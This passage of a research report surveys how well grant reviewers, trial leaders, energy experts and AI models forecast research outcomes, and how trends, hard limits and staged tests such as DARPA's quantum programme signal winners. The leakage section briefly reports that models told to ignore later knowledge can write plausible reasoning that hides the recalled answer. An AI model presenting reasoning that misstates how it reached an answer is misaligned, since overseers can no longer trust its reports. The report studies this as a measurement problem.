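or just under 1 per cent. If the scores had been spread as widely as in the full set, with a standard deviation of about 10, the same slope would have explained about 2.6 per cent. Reviewers' scores predict less among the best proposals partly because those proposals have similar scores. Even over the whole range, the scores are much better at predicting the average of a thousand grants than at predicting which of two grants will do better.

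Fang and colleagues also conclude that scores between 3 and 20 do not distinguish good grants from better ones. This may be too strong, because they looked for scores whose grants did significantly better than those at every poorer score. That test can easily miss a gradual trend, since the difference between neighboring scores such as 7 and 8 would be small.

Both analyses cover only funded grants, so they can't show what rejected applicants would have achieved. Citations are also an imperfect guide to which approach will succeed, since scientists may cite a fashionable approach thousands of times before abandoning it.

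### Trial leaders and cancer researchers

Jonathan Kimmelman's group at McGill University asked scientists for probabilities, which are easier to mark. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who knows nothing about the events can score 0.25 by always saying 50 per cent.

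*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022) reports a survey of the leaders of newly registered trials about their own projects, to which 740 replied. The researchers stopped collecting results in June 2019, once about 100 trials had reported their main outcome. The leaders' average Brier score for predicting whether that outcome would be positive was 0.25, no better than always saying 50 per cent. They did worse at predicting whether they would recruit enough patients (0.38) and much worse at predicting whether they would finish on time (0.52).

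The leaders' forecasts did help distinguish trials that succeeded from trials that failed. When a successful trial was compared with a failed one, the successful trial had the higher forecast about 76 per cent of the time. But the probabilities were consistently too high, so a funder could have learned more from how the forecasts ranked the trials than from the probabilities themselves. Only about one in six of the people surveyed replied, and those who did may have been unusually confident.

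Researchers can be too optimistic even about other people's work. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), Kimmelman and colleagues asked cancer researchers to forecast the results of attempts to repeat published laboratory experiments. Five attempts had reported results by the time of scoring, and none had succeeded. The researchers had given an average probability of about 75 per cent that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect, and these forecasts had a Brier score of 0.55. They gave lower probabilities that the effect would be as large as the original, and those forecasts scored 0.26.

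Specialists in the topic predicted statistical significance less accurately than other cancer researchers did (0.61 against 0.52). Because all five attempts failed, the study could measure only how optimistic the researchers were, not whether they could tell a sound experiment from a doubtful one.

### Energy costs

Experts on energy technology have tended to make the opposite mistake. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared experts' earlier forecasts of what six technologies would cost in 2019 with forecasts from simple models that extend past trends. The models assume that costs fall steadily either with time or with total production.

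The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central estimates were closer to it. Almost all the forecasts from both sources were still too high. Meng and colleagues suggest that costs fell faster than expected because government policies and market changes sped up progress across the whole energy sector.

If one set of policies did make several technologies cheaper, the six forecasts are not six separate tests, which limits what the result shows. Laura Diaz Anadon, another member of the team, makes a similar point in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* and calls for more research beyond this period and these related technologies. The models also need a record of past costs, which a new approach doesn't have.

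Experts may be more useful if they are asked how complicated a technology is today, which they can observe, instead of what it will cost in ten years. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much builders had to customise it for each site, then used the answers to look up how quickly the costs of similar technologies had fallen. For solar and wind power, 83 to 100 per cent of the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs. Overlap is a lenient test, because a wide enough range will overlap with almost anything, and Sievert's team applied it after the costs were known.

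A funder can't correct expert forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction, because trial leaders were too optimistic and energy experts were too pessimistic.

### AI systems that predict results

Language models are trained on far more papers than any scientist has read, and might have learned patterns that specialists miss. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a benchmark called BrainBench. Specialists rewrote 200 abstracts from a neuroscience journal to report different results, and the task was to pick the real abstract from each pair.

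The models didn't answer in words. Luo and colleagues measured each abstract's perplexity, which is low when a model finds the text unsurprising:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th word (or part of a word) after reading the ones before it. They counted the abstract with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. The models averaged 81.4 per cent, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4 per cent. On the questions where people claimed the most expertise, they still reached only 66.2 per cent.

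BrainBench is easier than real forecasting because the test-taker sees the true result and only has to distinguish it from one false version. The models used the description of the methods, since they performed much worse when they saw only the altered sentences. But *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also did very well. A model can apparently do well by matching statistical patterns, without reasoning about the brain as a neuroscientist would. Those patterns may still contain information about how experiments tend to turn out.

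#### Which of two ideas will work better?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a forecaster could tell which of two ideas from the same AI paper, such as two ways to get round a chatbot's safeguards, did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The forecaster saw descriptions of the ideas but not the results. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose correctly about 52 per cent of the time, even with help from a program that searched for earlier papers. After training on 6,000 older pairs, it chose correctly on 77 per cent of 1,585 new ones.

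Wen's team then recruited 25 specialists in language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), while the trained system was right for 29 (64.4 per cent). The comparison is suggestive, but the sample is small. The specialists also spent only about nine minutes on each answer.

Predicting results from published papers may be easier, because researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the old ones. Wen's team checked for this and found that the system did about equally well when the older idea won. They also tested it on 33 pairs of unpublished ideas, which other researchers had spent about 100 hours each testing. It got 21 right (63.6 per cent), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

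The strongest results from 2026 come from models with no special training for the task. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI systems propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs and ran the experiments. Five leading models predicted, without seeing the results, how much each change would help or hurt. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, did best, getting the direction right for 82 per cent of the changes. Its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49 with the results, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

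Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea that a forecaster ranks highest gives you on average $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the gain from the best idea. For Opus 5.5 that is about 70 per cent, which would help a laboratory avoid many failed experiments. But all five models underestimated the big effects, which often decide which approach succeeds. Bansal's team had also asked for half of the changes to make the program worse, and spotting those may be easier than ranking ideas that were all meant to succeed.

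#### How close is that to the best possible forecast?

Some results are partly luck, so even a perfect forecaster would make errors. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimated how large those errors would be. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments and divided each error by the typical change between earlier experiments in the same project. Using the project's last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.608. To find the lower limit, they ran 24 of the experiments nine times each with different random starting points, and calculated that no forecaster could get an average error below about 0.211. The best models' average error was about halfway between these two figures.

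The same models were good at choosing experiments. Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time, although the uncertainty range for its efficiency was wide, at 1.15 to 4.37 times that of the human attempts. But Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' solutions and found no component that was new to the literature. They did not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving.

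AI models forecast research results considerably better when they are given lessons from earlier experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) collected more than 2,600 records of AI experiments and found that lessons from past experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between models' predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. Providing these lessons could help more than switching to a different model or having a model reason for longer.

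Models have done worse at predicting how a single training run will continue. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), no forecaster did better overall than assuming the score would stay the same. When progress had stopped, the models tended to predict gains that never came. So a model that compares ideas well may still be poor at predicting how much progress one of them will make.

#### Outside machine learning

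Models have had more trouble with the natural sciences. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) paid specialists to turn recent papers in physics, chemistry and biology into 405 questions about experimental results. The models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, answered between 14 and 26 per cent correctly, and human experts answered about 20 per cent correctly. Some questions were multiple choice and others required a number or a written answer, so there is no single score to expect from guessing.

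The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their own predictions were reliable. They rated how predictable each result was without doing the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80 per cent on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent whatever rating they gave. A forecaster who is usually wrong but can identify the few reliable answers may be more useful to a funder than one who is right slightly more often.

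*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes CUSP, the test that comes closest to comparing approaches. It was built from 4,760 scientific advances, such as a new way to make opioid painkillers work better in mice without more side effects on the heart and breathing. Models had to say whether such an advance would happen by a certain date, which of four technical routes would lead to it, how they would attempt it themselves, and when it would appear. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken, on advances made public after its training data ended.

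| Question | GPT-5.4's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four routes will lead to the advance? | 79.2% right | 25% by guessing |
| Will it happen by this date? | 49.1% right | 57.0% by always answering no |
| What method would you use? | 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the method that worked | None given |
| When will it appear? | Typically 6.5 months too late | Always giving the average date scored much higher |

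GPT-5.4 was good at recognising the approach that worked but poor at proposing it. This is a serious limitation because funders don't start with four options known to include one that works. For example, the options in the lithography votes of the 1990s did not include the water-based method that chipmakers used next.

The results on timing are harder to interpret because Wu's team drew their questions from advances that had already happened. GPT-5.4 predicted that the opioid advance would come in November 2029, for example, but it appeared in December 2025. A sensible forecaster allows for the chance that an advance will take ten years or never come, so their predictions will look too late on a list that leaves out the slow advances. The "average date" in the comparison was also calculated from the answers, so no real forecaster could have used it.

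### Had the models already seen the answers?

A language model's training data may include the result it is asked to forecast, in which case it is recalling the result rather than forecasting it. Researchers call this leakage. Instructing a model to ignore everything after a certain date does not reliably prevent it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that models can produce a plausible argument that mentions no later events but still leads to the answer they recall. The effect was larger in models trained to reason at length, even though their written reasoning looked cleaner.

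It is safer to test a model only on questions that were unresolved when its training data ended. *WorldReasoner* (2026) removed every question that had opened before that date, and warns that scores without this filter can greatly exaggerate a model's ability. *BioStudyBench* (2026) used only biomedical papers that first appeared after June 2026, the latest training cut-off among the models it tested. It excluded 95 papers because earlier drafts were already online.

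The studies above vary in how well they rule out forecasters having already seen the results. BrainBench checked for signs that models had memorised the abstracts and found none, and the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. Bansal's team ran new experiments, so nobody could have read the results, although the tasks came from old public competitions whose winning methods are online. Wen's 33 unpublished pairs are the cleanest test of competing ideas, but also the smallest.

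*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) has a less obvious kind of leakage. Mule and colleagues built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public league tables of AI results, and trained a small model that chose the better idea 77.1 per cent of the time, against 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. However, the training and test ideas came from the same years, so the small model could have learned from one 2020 paper that a technique worked, then applied this to another 2020 paper. A forecaster in 2019 would not have had this useful knowledge. Mule and colleagues report that the skill carried over to a separate set of papers from 2024 onwards.

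Human forecasters can also already know the outcomes they are asked to predict. Wu's team gave 100 questions about AI advances to human volunteers and to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, along with the same background material. The volunteers were right about whether an advance would happen 73 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was right 52.5 per cent of the time. Many of the advances had already happened when the volunteers answered, and the team could only ask them to skip any they recognised.

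### From single experiments to whole approaches

These forecasters' tasks were much easier to score than a choice between approaches as different as vortices and gravitation, or a uranium separation plant and a plutonium reactor. Bansal's team could settle the question by running an experiment that produced a number. Wen's two ideas came from the same paper, so both had been tested on the same benchmarks. Neural networks and physical simulations of proteins had no common test until John Moult and colleagues created one.

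A single experiment also tests an idea as it stands, while an approach changes as people work on it, as AlphaFold did between 2018 and 2020. Forecasting an approach's success ten years ahead means guessing what its supporters will invent, how many there will be and who will fund them. A model's 82 per cent accuracy about the next change to a program doesn't show that it can do any of this.

The skills may be related, since researchers develop a sense of which methods tend to work. But grant reviewers have that sense too, and it did little to help them predict which of two strong proposals would do better. Wu and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their results apply to whole fields and paradigms.

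A direct test would need several steps:

1. Choose current problems on which people are pursuing at least two very different approaches. The organisers would have to do this before anyone knows the winners, and include dull problems as well as famous ones.
2. Define winning for each problem, for example as the first approach to reach a certain accuracy or the one most widely used in 2036. The options should include "a combination", "none of them" and "something not on this list".
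3. Ask specialists, outsiders and AI systems for probabilities, and publish them with the date.
4. Ask for separate forecasts under different funding, such as equal budgets and the budgets people expect. Otherwise a forecaster can score well simply by predicting where the money will go.
5. Record what a naive forecaster would say. One could give every approach the same chance, and another could always back the current leader or the best-funded approach.
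6. Repeat the forecasts every year until the results are in, to measure how early the good forecasters pulled ahead of the naive ones.

A test of whether specialists can predict the winning approach would have to be large. If they pick the winner of a two-way contest 65 per cent of the time, it would take about 85 independent contests to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, at the usual level of statistical significance, that they do better than a coin toss. Many contests are not independent. Someone who believed in neural networks in 2010 would have been right about image recognition, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, but all three correct predictions would have come from the same belief.

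Nobody appears to have run a test like this. The lithographers recorded their votes in advance, but on only one problem. Christiano and Yudkowsky gave probabilities for an AI gold medal in mathematics, but didn't predict which method would win it. Wu's team has started a "Time Capsule" of questions whose answers are still unknown, covering AI benchmarks, scientific awards and future technologies. One question was when an AI would reach 83 per cent on a test of computer use, where the best score at the time was 79.6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in May 2026, earlier than any of the forecasting models had predicted. The Time Capsule has the dated, open questions that a direct test needs, and its organisers could add some about rival approaches. If they did so this year, ten-year forecasts could not be scored until 2036.

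## Which early signs and staged tests help to identify a winner?

Most funders cannot wait until 2036 to learn who forecasts well, so they have to judge approaches by the evidence they already have. Engineers, economists and AI researchers have suggested looking at whether physics or mathematics rules an approach out, how fast it is improving, whether it can use growing computing power, and whether the other things it depends on are ready. Each of these signs has helped identify some winners but has also misled well-informed people.

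### Hard limits

In the late 1920s propeller aircraft were getting faster every year, but a few engineers could calculate that this would stop. A propeller's tip moves forward with the aircraft while it also goes round, so its speed is

$$\sqrt{v^2 + (\pi D n)^2}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the aircraft, $D$ the propeller's diameter and $n$ the number of turns per second. At 200 metres per second (720 km/h), the tips of a three-metre propeller turning 23 times a second move at about 295 metres per second. That is close to the speed of sound at high altitude, where propellers lose much of their efficiency. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930, and the first jet aircraft flew in 1939, the same year that a propeller aircraft set a new speed record. The historian Edward Constant called such cases "presumptive anomalies", because science showed that the technology would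 fail before it had actually done so.

Chip engineers tried the same kind of argument on optical lithography and got it wrong for decades. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed their reasoning. In the formula for the smallest printable feature ($k$ times wavelength divided by numerical aperture), the experts of 1977 took $k$ to be about 1 and the largest useful aperture to be about 0.167, and they doubted that wavelengths below 240 nanometres were practical. The limit was therefore

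$$1 \times \frac{0.24}{0.167} \approx 1.44 \text{ micrometres}$$

Their reason for the low aperture was depth of focus, which is $0.5 \times \text{wavelength} / \text{aperture}^2$ and so shrinks as the lens widens. Chipmakers wanted this depth to be at least three times the size of the smallest feature. With $k = 1$, that requires an aperture of at most $0.5/3$, or about 0.17.

The arithmetic was right, but the values in the formula could be improved. Chipmakers learned to work with a shallower depth of focus, lens makers reached apertures of 0.43, and better light-sensitive coatings brought $k$ down to 0.8 in production. With those values the same formula gives 0.45 micrometres, less than a third of the supposed limit. By 1994 experts had lowered their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement for optical lithography within three or four years. Immersion machines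 later printed features of about 0.04 micrometres in a single pass.

Henderson thinks years of small improvements had made the engineers' assumptions about lenses and customers so familiar that they mistook current performance for a physical limit. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. Henderson also points out that if X-rays had taken over on schedule, the limit would have looked like simple physics in hindsight.

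Even a mathematical proof that a method cannot solve a problem applies only to the method as stated. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no procedure with a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts. The task becomes easy if the ruler has two marks on it, as Archimedes knew. Minsky and Papert's proofs about the limits of simple neural networks were also correct, but adding layers overcame those limits.

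One way to check a claimed limit is to recalculate it using the most favorable value anyone can defend for each assumption. Better propeller design could add some speed, but it couldn't change the speed of sound. The lithographers' limit depended on three adjustable numbers, and modest changes to two of them were enough to get past it.

### Rate of improvement

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aircraft fell by a steady proportion every time the total number built doubled. Wright's law says that

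$$\text{cost} = a\,x^{-b}$$

where $x$ is the total number produced so far and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each technology. If $b$ is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by about 20 per cent. The main alternative is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year, however much anyone produces.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and several other formulas on 62 technologies, from computer memory to beer. For each year in the records, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data only and compared the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

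The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If output grows by a steady percentage each year and cost falls by a steady percentage each year, then cost also falls by a steady percentage with each doubling of output. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.

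If production causes a technology to improve, as Wright's law suggests, then buying more of it makes it cheaper, and a government can partly create the winner it predicts. If improvement depends on time instead, the government could save its money and wait. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from records in which output rises over time.

#### How far ahead can a trend reach?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such forecasts go wrong, using 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, meaning that each year's surprise permanently shifts the path. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

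$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

where $\tau$ is how many years ahead the forecast looks and $m$ is how many years of past changes the forecaster used. The first term comes from future surprises, and the second from having measured the trend imperfectly. For a forecast ten years ahead, twenty years of data give $10 + 5 = 15$, while five years give $10 + 20 = 30$. New approaches have short records, so their trends are the least reliable.

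Farmer and Lafond applied a refined version to solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10 per cent a year. They imagined a competitor that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not getting cheaper. On the expected trend, solar would match the competitor's cost after about eleven years, in 2024. But even if the competitor's cost never fluctuates, their formula gives solar only an even chance of being cheaper by then, and about a 72 per cent chance by 2030.

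The formula's central forecast for the price of panels in 2024 is about 27 cents per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95 per cent range from 6 cents to $1.28. Chinese factories were selling panels for roughly 10 cents per watt by the end of 2024. The forecast was right about the direction and its range included the actual price, but a range that wide would not help much in choosing between two close rivals.

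#### When will the lines cross?

Suppose one approach has an error of 100 that halves every 2 years, and its rival has an error of 20 that halves every 10. They are level when

$$100 \times 2^{-t/2} = 20 \times 2^{-t/10}$$

which gives $t = \log_2 5 \,/\, (1/2 - 1/10) \approx 5.8$ years. If the first approach's error really halves every 3 years, the crossing comes after about 10 years instead. If its error is falling towards a floor of 15, it never catches up.

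| What the first approach's error is doing | After 1 year | After 2 years | Overtakes the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 2 years | 71 | 50 | After 5.8 years |
| Halving every 3 years | 79 | 63 | After about 10 years |
| Falling towards a floor of 15 | 75 | 58 | Never |
| (The rival's error) | 19 | 17 | |

After a year of testing, the three cases differ by a few points, and measurement noise could easily hide differences that small. Following Laudan's advice to pursue whichever approach is improving fastest would mean choosing the first approach in all three cases.

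Some technologies also become more expensive over time. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States roughly doubled or tripled over the decades that Farmer and Lafond examined, and for much of that time forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Nagy's team included only technologies with at least ten years of cost and production figures, which leaves out approaches that failed in the laboratory. The trends are therefore more useful for predicting how products will improve than for predicting which research ideas will become products.

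### Use of growing computation

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, proposed a different sign in "The Bitter Lesson", which is whether a method can make use of more computing power. He argued that researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed, so they build their own knowledge into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first. But computers keep getting cheaper, and methods that can use the extra power, mainly search and learning, eventually overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people play.

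Forecasters can easily apply this rule in advance by asking how well an approach would work with a thousand times more computing power. Before 2012, this test would have favoured neural networks over hand-designed image features.

The ability to use more computing power would have been a less helpful sign in weather forecasting. Physical models can use almost any amount of it. Halving the distance between grid points multiplies the work by about eight, because the model has four times as many columns of air to follow and must take time steps half as long. Forecasters spent decades buying bigger computers to run finer grids, but learned models that run on a single chip still overtook the physical models on most measures. Protein simulation also lost to learned methods, despite its purpose-built supercomputer. Sutton could reply that equations are a form of built-in human knowledge. That seems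 fair, but it means that the ability to use more computing power is not enough to identify a winner.

Within days of the essay's publication, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in "A Better Lesson" that the successful methods contained more human design than Sutton allowed. For example, people usually design image-recognition networks with a structure that lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks also thought that the cost of so much computing had to count against an approach.

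#### The dispute over language models

Large language models look like the best recent evidence for Sutton's rule. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that a model's error in predicting text falls steadily as developers use more computing power. The relationship has the same form as Wright's law, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11 per cent. Developers could infer from this that larger models would predict text better, but not which problems those models would be able to solve.

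In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models use vast amounts of computing but also rely on human knowledge, in the form of text people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

Yann LeCun, who helped to develop the networks used for image recognition, has argued for world models as a rival approach. A world model learns to predict what will happen next in its surroundings, including the effects of its own actions, so a planner can use it to test actions before taking them. LeCun bases his case partly on an estimate that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much information through the eyes as the largest language models had from text.

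In 2025 a team at Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of video from robots. The model could then guide robot arms in two unfamiliar laboratories to pick up and move unfamiliar objects, succeeding in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. This is good evidence that the approach deserves more work, although moving objects on a table requires far less than general intelligence. In November 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company to pursue the approach.

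LeCun had also offered something like a hard limit. In talks in 2023 he argued that if each word a language model produces has a probability $e$ of taking it off course, the chance that an answer of $n$ words is still right is

$$(1-e)^n$$

which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. With an error rate of one in a thousand, only 37 per cent of 1,000-word answers would be correct. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Developers have since undermined both assumptions by training models to check their work and by giving them tools that catch mistakes. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude has 17 million lines. If one line in a million had been wrong, with no chance to correct it, the whole proof would have had about one chance in 24 million of being right. Because Lean rejects any invalid step, the author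 of a proof can find the mistake and try again.

Many AI researchers shared LeCun's doubts about scaling. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Four months later language models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the Riemann proof followed in November 2026.

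These results are strong evidence against the idea that language models were near their limit in early 2025. They do not settle the survey question, which had no deadline and no agreed test for general intelligence. Developers also now train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and let them work much longer on each one, so people can disagree about whether this is still scaling up the approach of 2025.

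Sutton's rule also cannot be used to predict whether language models or world models will win, because both learn from data and improve with more computing power. The rule is most useful for choosing between a learned method and a hand-built one, which is no longer the main choice that AI developers face.

### Readiness of everything else

A new method can be better in the laboratory for decades without replacing the old one. The electrical engineer Fabian Pease recalls that researchers used electron beams to draw lines less than 100 nanometres wide in 1960 and reached 10 nanometres three years later. Electron beams still did not displace light in chipmaking. Pease concludes that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to displace it.

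*Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) offers a more specific explanation, based on a study of all ten new generations of lithography equipment that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. At launch, each could print finer features than the leading method, and customers were eager for them, yet some generations took over within a few years and others never did.

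For each contest, Adner and Kapoor asked whether the new machine needed new masks and resists (the light-sensitive coatings on the wafer) or chipmakers could reuse the ones they had, and how much the old method could still improve. A 2011 draft of the study gives the following times from first sale to market leadership.

| Masks and resists for the new method | Old method's room to improve | New methods | Time to take the lead |
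|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ready | Little | Two early methods, 436-nanometre light, immersion | 3 years on average |
| Mostly ready | A lot | 365-nanometre light | 7 years |
| Not ready | Little | Electron beams, X-rays | Never |
| Not ready | A lot | 248-, 193- and 157-nanometre light | Over 11 years on average; the last never did |

Machines using 248-nanometre light went on sale in 1988 and took eleven years to lead the market, because existing resists did not work well at that wavelength. The number of conference papers about the resist problem peaked in 1994 and then fell sharply, while sales of the machines rose rapidly. Anyone could have counted those papers at the time, so the count is a more practical sign than most.

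A new technology can be ready for use and still take years to overtake its rival. Chipmakers could reuse their masks and resists with the 365-nanometre machines, but these took seven years to overtake the older machines because lens makers kept improving the older ones. Work on a new method can even improve its rival. Engineers developing 157-nanometre lithography had to make better lens materials, which also improved the 193-nanometre machines the new method was supposed to replace.

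The industry also decided how far to push the old methods. Its 1991 roadmap said that 248-nanometre light would reach its limit at 250-nanometre features. When the next generation ran late, companies moved research money back to 248-nanometre light, and by 2001 they were using it to print 130-nanometre features.

Adner and Kapoor's table fits the history very well, but it would have been harder to fill in beforehand. They measured the old method's room to improve by how much it did improve after its rival arrived, which nobody could have known at the start. Ten contests in one industry are also few for four categories, and only one contest falls in the second row. They had expected a method in the third row to take over rapidly once its supporting parts were ready, but another optical method overtook electron beams and X-rays before theirs were.

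Their more modest claim, that a forecaster can often tell that a technology will not take over, seems easier to defend. Their example was hydrogen cars. Even if engineers perfected the fuel cell in four years rather than eight, a network of hydrogen stations would take decades to build, and drivers would have nowhere to fill up without one. Fifteen years after that draft, hydrogen cars are still rare.

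### Testing in stages: the quantum computing contest

Because each sign is unreliable on its own, a funder may prefer to spend a little on many approaches, test them, and spend more on those that pass. The US military's research agency, DARPA, is doing this with quantum computers.

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and this should make it far faster at solving some problems. Qubits are fragile, so a useful machine will probably need a great many, most of them to correct errors. Companies disagree about what to make qubits from. DARPA listed these participants in its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative on 8 October 2026.

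| What holds the qubit | In the final stage, C | In stages A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Single atoms held by light | Atom Computing | QuEra |
| Electrically charged atoms | IonQ | Quantinuum |
| Superconducting circuits | IBM | Google, Nord Quantique |
| Electrons or atoms in silicon | Diraq | Photonic, Quantum Motion, Silicon Quantum Computing |
| Particles of light | PsiQuantum | Xanadu, Quandela (a hybrid with electron spins) |
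| "Topological" states in a superconducting device | Microsoft | None |

DARPA's target is to have a machine by 2033 whose computing is worth more than it costs. It chose its first entrants after reading their proposals and hearing a day of presentations from each, according to its April 2025 announcement. The companies then go through three stages, each much more expensive than the last.

| Stage | What the company does | Maximum award | What the stage can reveal |
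|---|---|---|---|
| A | Describes a complete machine and a plausible way to build it | $1 million | Missing parts, contradictions, conflicts with known physics |
| B | Writes a research plan, with its risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them | $15 million | Whether the company knows what could go wrong, and which components do not exist yet |
| C | Works with government testers to check that it can build the machine and that it will work | $300 million | Whether real hardware performs as the plan said, and how fast it is improving |

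The stages check for much the same signs as those described above. A physicist can spot a hard limit in a Stage A design for a tiny fraction of the cost of building the machine. Stage B exposes problems like the missing resist. Testers can measure a trend only in Stage C. *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage* (Edwards, 2026) reports that IonQ's agreement runs through 2029 and that DARPA will test several generations of IonQ's machines against the company's own technical plan. IBM plans to deliver Starling, its first machine able to keep correcting its own errors, in 2029. IBM (2026) describes Stage C as extensive testing by independent experts, covering hardware, systems engineering and overall design.

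A company's stage in the contest does not necessarily show how advanced its technology is. Google, a leader in superconducting hardware, is in Stage A because it joined later than most, in September 2025. Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached the final stage through an earlier DARPA pilot programme. DARPA's list includes only companies with a current contract, so a missing company may just be between stages.

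Each company in DARPA's programme has to meet the same standard, and all or none of them might meet it. DARPA also says that it is not trying to narrow the field to a few winners. The programme therefore differs from down-selection, in which a funder cuts the number of approaches as results come in.

#### What are the odds?

DARPA estimates that at least one company is more likely than not to succeed by 2033, because the obstacles differ from one technology to another. If the six companies in Stage C had independent chances, each would need only about an 11 per cent chance of success to make the overall odds even:

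$$1 - (1 - 0.11)^6 \approx 0.50$$

But the chances are probably not independent. Every machine needs programs valuable enough to justify its cost, and that value depends on what ordinary computers can do more cheaply. If ordinary computers and AI keep improving, all six could miss the target, as the new lithography methods did when optical printing improved. DARPA's reasoning is sound for technical problems with atoms, circuits and lasers, but it is weaker for this market problem.

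#### When a shared test picks the wrong approach

Giving every machine the same test and ranking the scores would be simpler. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories have developed the QUOPS benchmark for this kind of comparison, and *QUOPS Benchmark* (Ivezic, 2026) reports scores for hardware from Google, IBM and Quantinuum. The benchmark also measures how much performance a machine loses when it corrects its errors, which is valuable because every company's machines will face that loss.

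A benchmark that tests working machines can only score approaches that already have them. PsiQuantum plans to manufacture optical chips in large numbers and go almost directly to a very large machine, so a small early prototype would be weak evidence of whether the plan will work. Microsoft hopes that its qubits will need much less error correction, but in 2025 physicists were still disputing whether it had made one. If either approach scores nothing today, the benchmark cannot show whether it does not work or could still be the best in 2033.

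The choice of measure matters among working quantum computers too. Charged atoms make few errors but are slow, superconducting circuits are perhaps a thousand times faster, and neutral atoms have been relatively easy to assemble in large numbers. Contests on accuracy, speed and size would therefore each favour a different company. CASP avoided much of this problem because it scored the accuracy of protein structures, which was what biologists wanted, so a newcomer with an unfamiliar method could win at its first attempt.

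An accurate test of the right measure can still eliminate the better approach if it is run too early. In the crossing example, a funder who tested both approaches after three years would find errors of 35 for the first and 16 for the second, and might drop the first. After ten years, the first would have had an error of 3 and the second 10. Chipmakers faced the same risk in 1997. Their early leader, X-ray lithography, was one of the methods that failed.

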